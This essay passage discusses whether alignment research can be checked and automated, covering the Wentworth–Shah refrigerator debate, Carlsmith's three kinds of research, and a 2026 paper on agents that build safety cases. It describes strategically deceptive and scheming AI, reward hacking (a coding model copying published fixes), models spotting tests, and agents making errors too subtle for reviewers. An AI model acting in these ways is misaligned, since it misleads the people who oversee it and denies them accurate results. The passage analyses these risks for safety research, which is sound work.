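Commenters replied that they could tell a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. One said that his research into popular products mostly turned up clever features he hadn't known about. Shah said that a refrigerator's hidden faults mattered to him only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

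When asked whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP, Wentworth answered that most real problems are outside it. He couldn't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. Nor could he check a proof that a refrigerator was the best, because he didn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof described them correctly. A commenter thought the difficulty was instead in specifying the problem, since choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theory sense until somebody says exactly what counts as a solution.

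The example is clearer if the buyer's question is divided up:

- Does it keep food cold? A thermometer will show this within a day.
- How much electricity does it use? A cheap meter will show this within a week or two.
- Will it still work in ten years? The buyer can't find out in time, but people who bought similar models can say something about it.
- Is it the best one for this buyer? Nobody knows exactly what would settle this.

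Building a refrigerator is far harder than answering any of the first three questions, so Shah is right about the slogan. Wentworth is right that buyers don't check everything that matters to them, and his example of chairs and desks that cause a sore neck hours later is convincing. Leike's example of supplements shows the same problem.

Refrigerators are also a poor guide to alignment research because their buyers can rely on laboratories, regulators, guarantees and the experience of millions of earlier customers, and lose only some money and food if they choose badly. The first AI system of its kind has no earlier users, and people might not be able to undo the decision to deploy it.

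Wentworth relied on this difference when a commenter accused him of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "most important ones are". He replied that he needed only one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival. His three candidates were whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it is building another AI system, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" matches ours in new situations. The commenter answered that deception takes many forms and that people can detect some of them. If people kept finding the simple forms, they would learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive systems, and could stop using it until they understood it better.

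That would help a great deal if companies stopped, but less if they instead trained the systems until the detectable forms disappeared, because the other forms would remain.

### Empirical, formal and conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith gives the name "conceptual alignment research" to work that people can't check by experiment or by formal methods. Here is an example of each of the three kinds:

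| Kind of research | Example | How people can check it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A training method meant to stop a model from lying | Train a model with it and count the lies on questions with known answers | Lies on questions that nobody can answer |
| Formal | A theorem that false claims lose under some debate protocol | Run a proof checker | Assumptions that real judges don't satisfy |
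| Conceptual | An argument about whether imitating a team of AI copies is safe | Read it, argue about it and look for counterexamples | A mistake that all the readers share |

Carlsmith proposes automating the first two kinds, doing a huge amount of both, and using the results to help automate the third safely. Leike's example of a fairly safe place to start is an AI system that only proves theorems, because a separate program can check every proof.

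A commenter under Wentworth's post hoped that most of alignment would be like proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He would feel comfortable overseeing a team of AI systems that was attempting such a proof. An engineer with 45 years' experience was less confident, because his own designs hardly ever worked as expected in practice. He listed ideas that had looked good until people had spent a fortune on them, including zeppelins and supersonic airliners. He worried that the first decisive attempt to align a superhuman system has to succeed.

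The division is useful, but the kinds depend on each other more than the table suggests. Researchers who reduce lying in one model have an empirical result, but they need conceptual work to decide whether it applies to a more capable model that can detect when people are testing it. They also need conceptual work to decide whether a theorem's assumptions fit real judges. They therefore can't leave all of it until last.

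Experts also have the most trouble agreeing about conceptual research. Leike observes that the best available measure of conceptual progress is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises a worry of Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that an AI system trained on research people don't know how to do will repeat their own bad ideas back to them. People have the advantage of grading the work instead of writing it, but the post says this advantage might be small, citing how confused people were in 2021 about the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

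That dispute is probably better evidence than the refrigerator example. Able people had read the same arguments for years, and many of them wanted to know who was right, but they still disagreed. The arguments would have been no easier to judge if an AI system had written one side.

### Research agents and safety cases

AI systems can now write code and run experiments for hours at a time, so the plan has become more specific. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one version. Developers build AI agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments and looking for failures, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming. The agents then help build a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use) for each new generation of agents. Each generation takes over more of the research.

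The plan starts with empirical work, as Carlsmith recommends, but people can't rely on any of it until they have confirmed that the agents aren't scheming. An agent counts as scheming in the paper if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective", which is very close to the first item on Wentworth's list of hard-to-verify properties. People have to check the first generation for this without help from agents they already trust.

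An agent can also pass that test and still do misleading work. The paper's definition allows for isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model that often looked up a published fix instead of repairing the bug itself. Similarly, a research agent assigned to reduce lying might, without any hidden plan, choose questions on which the model seldom lies.

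More experiments don't correct an error they all share. Suppose the agents measure honesty with a test that misses three lies in ten, all of them about the model's own intentions. A thousand experiments with this test will precisely measure how often the model tells other kinds of lies, but they will still miss the ones about its intentions. If the next generation of agents uses the same test, its safety case won't account for those lies either, and people may be more confident in it because so many results agree.

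Leike suggested measuring how good reviewers are by deliberately making some of a model's answers worse and seeing whether people notice. Developers could do the same with alignment research. They could plant errors in a sample of the agents' reports, some in the code and some in the reasoning, and count how many the reviewers find with and without AI assistance. This would give them an estimate of *f*, the share of bad work that gets accepted, before they relied on any of the agents' conclusions. The estimate would be too low if the agents had learned to make mistakes that are harder to spot than the planted ones.
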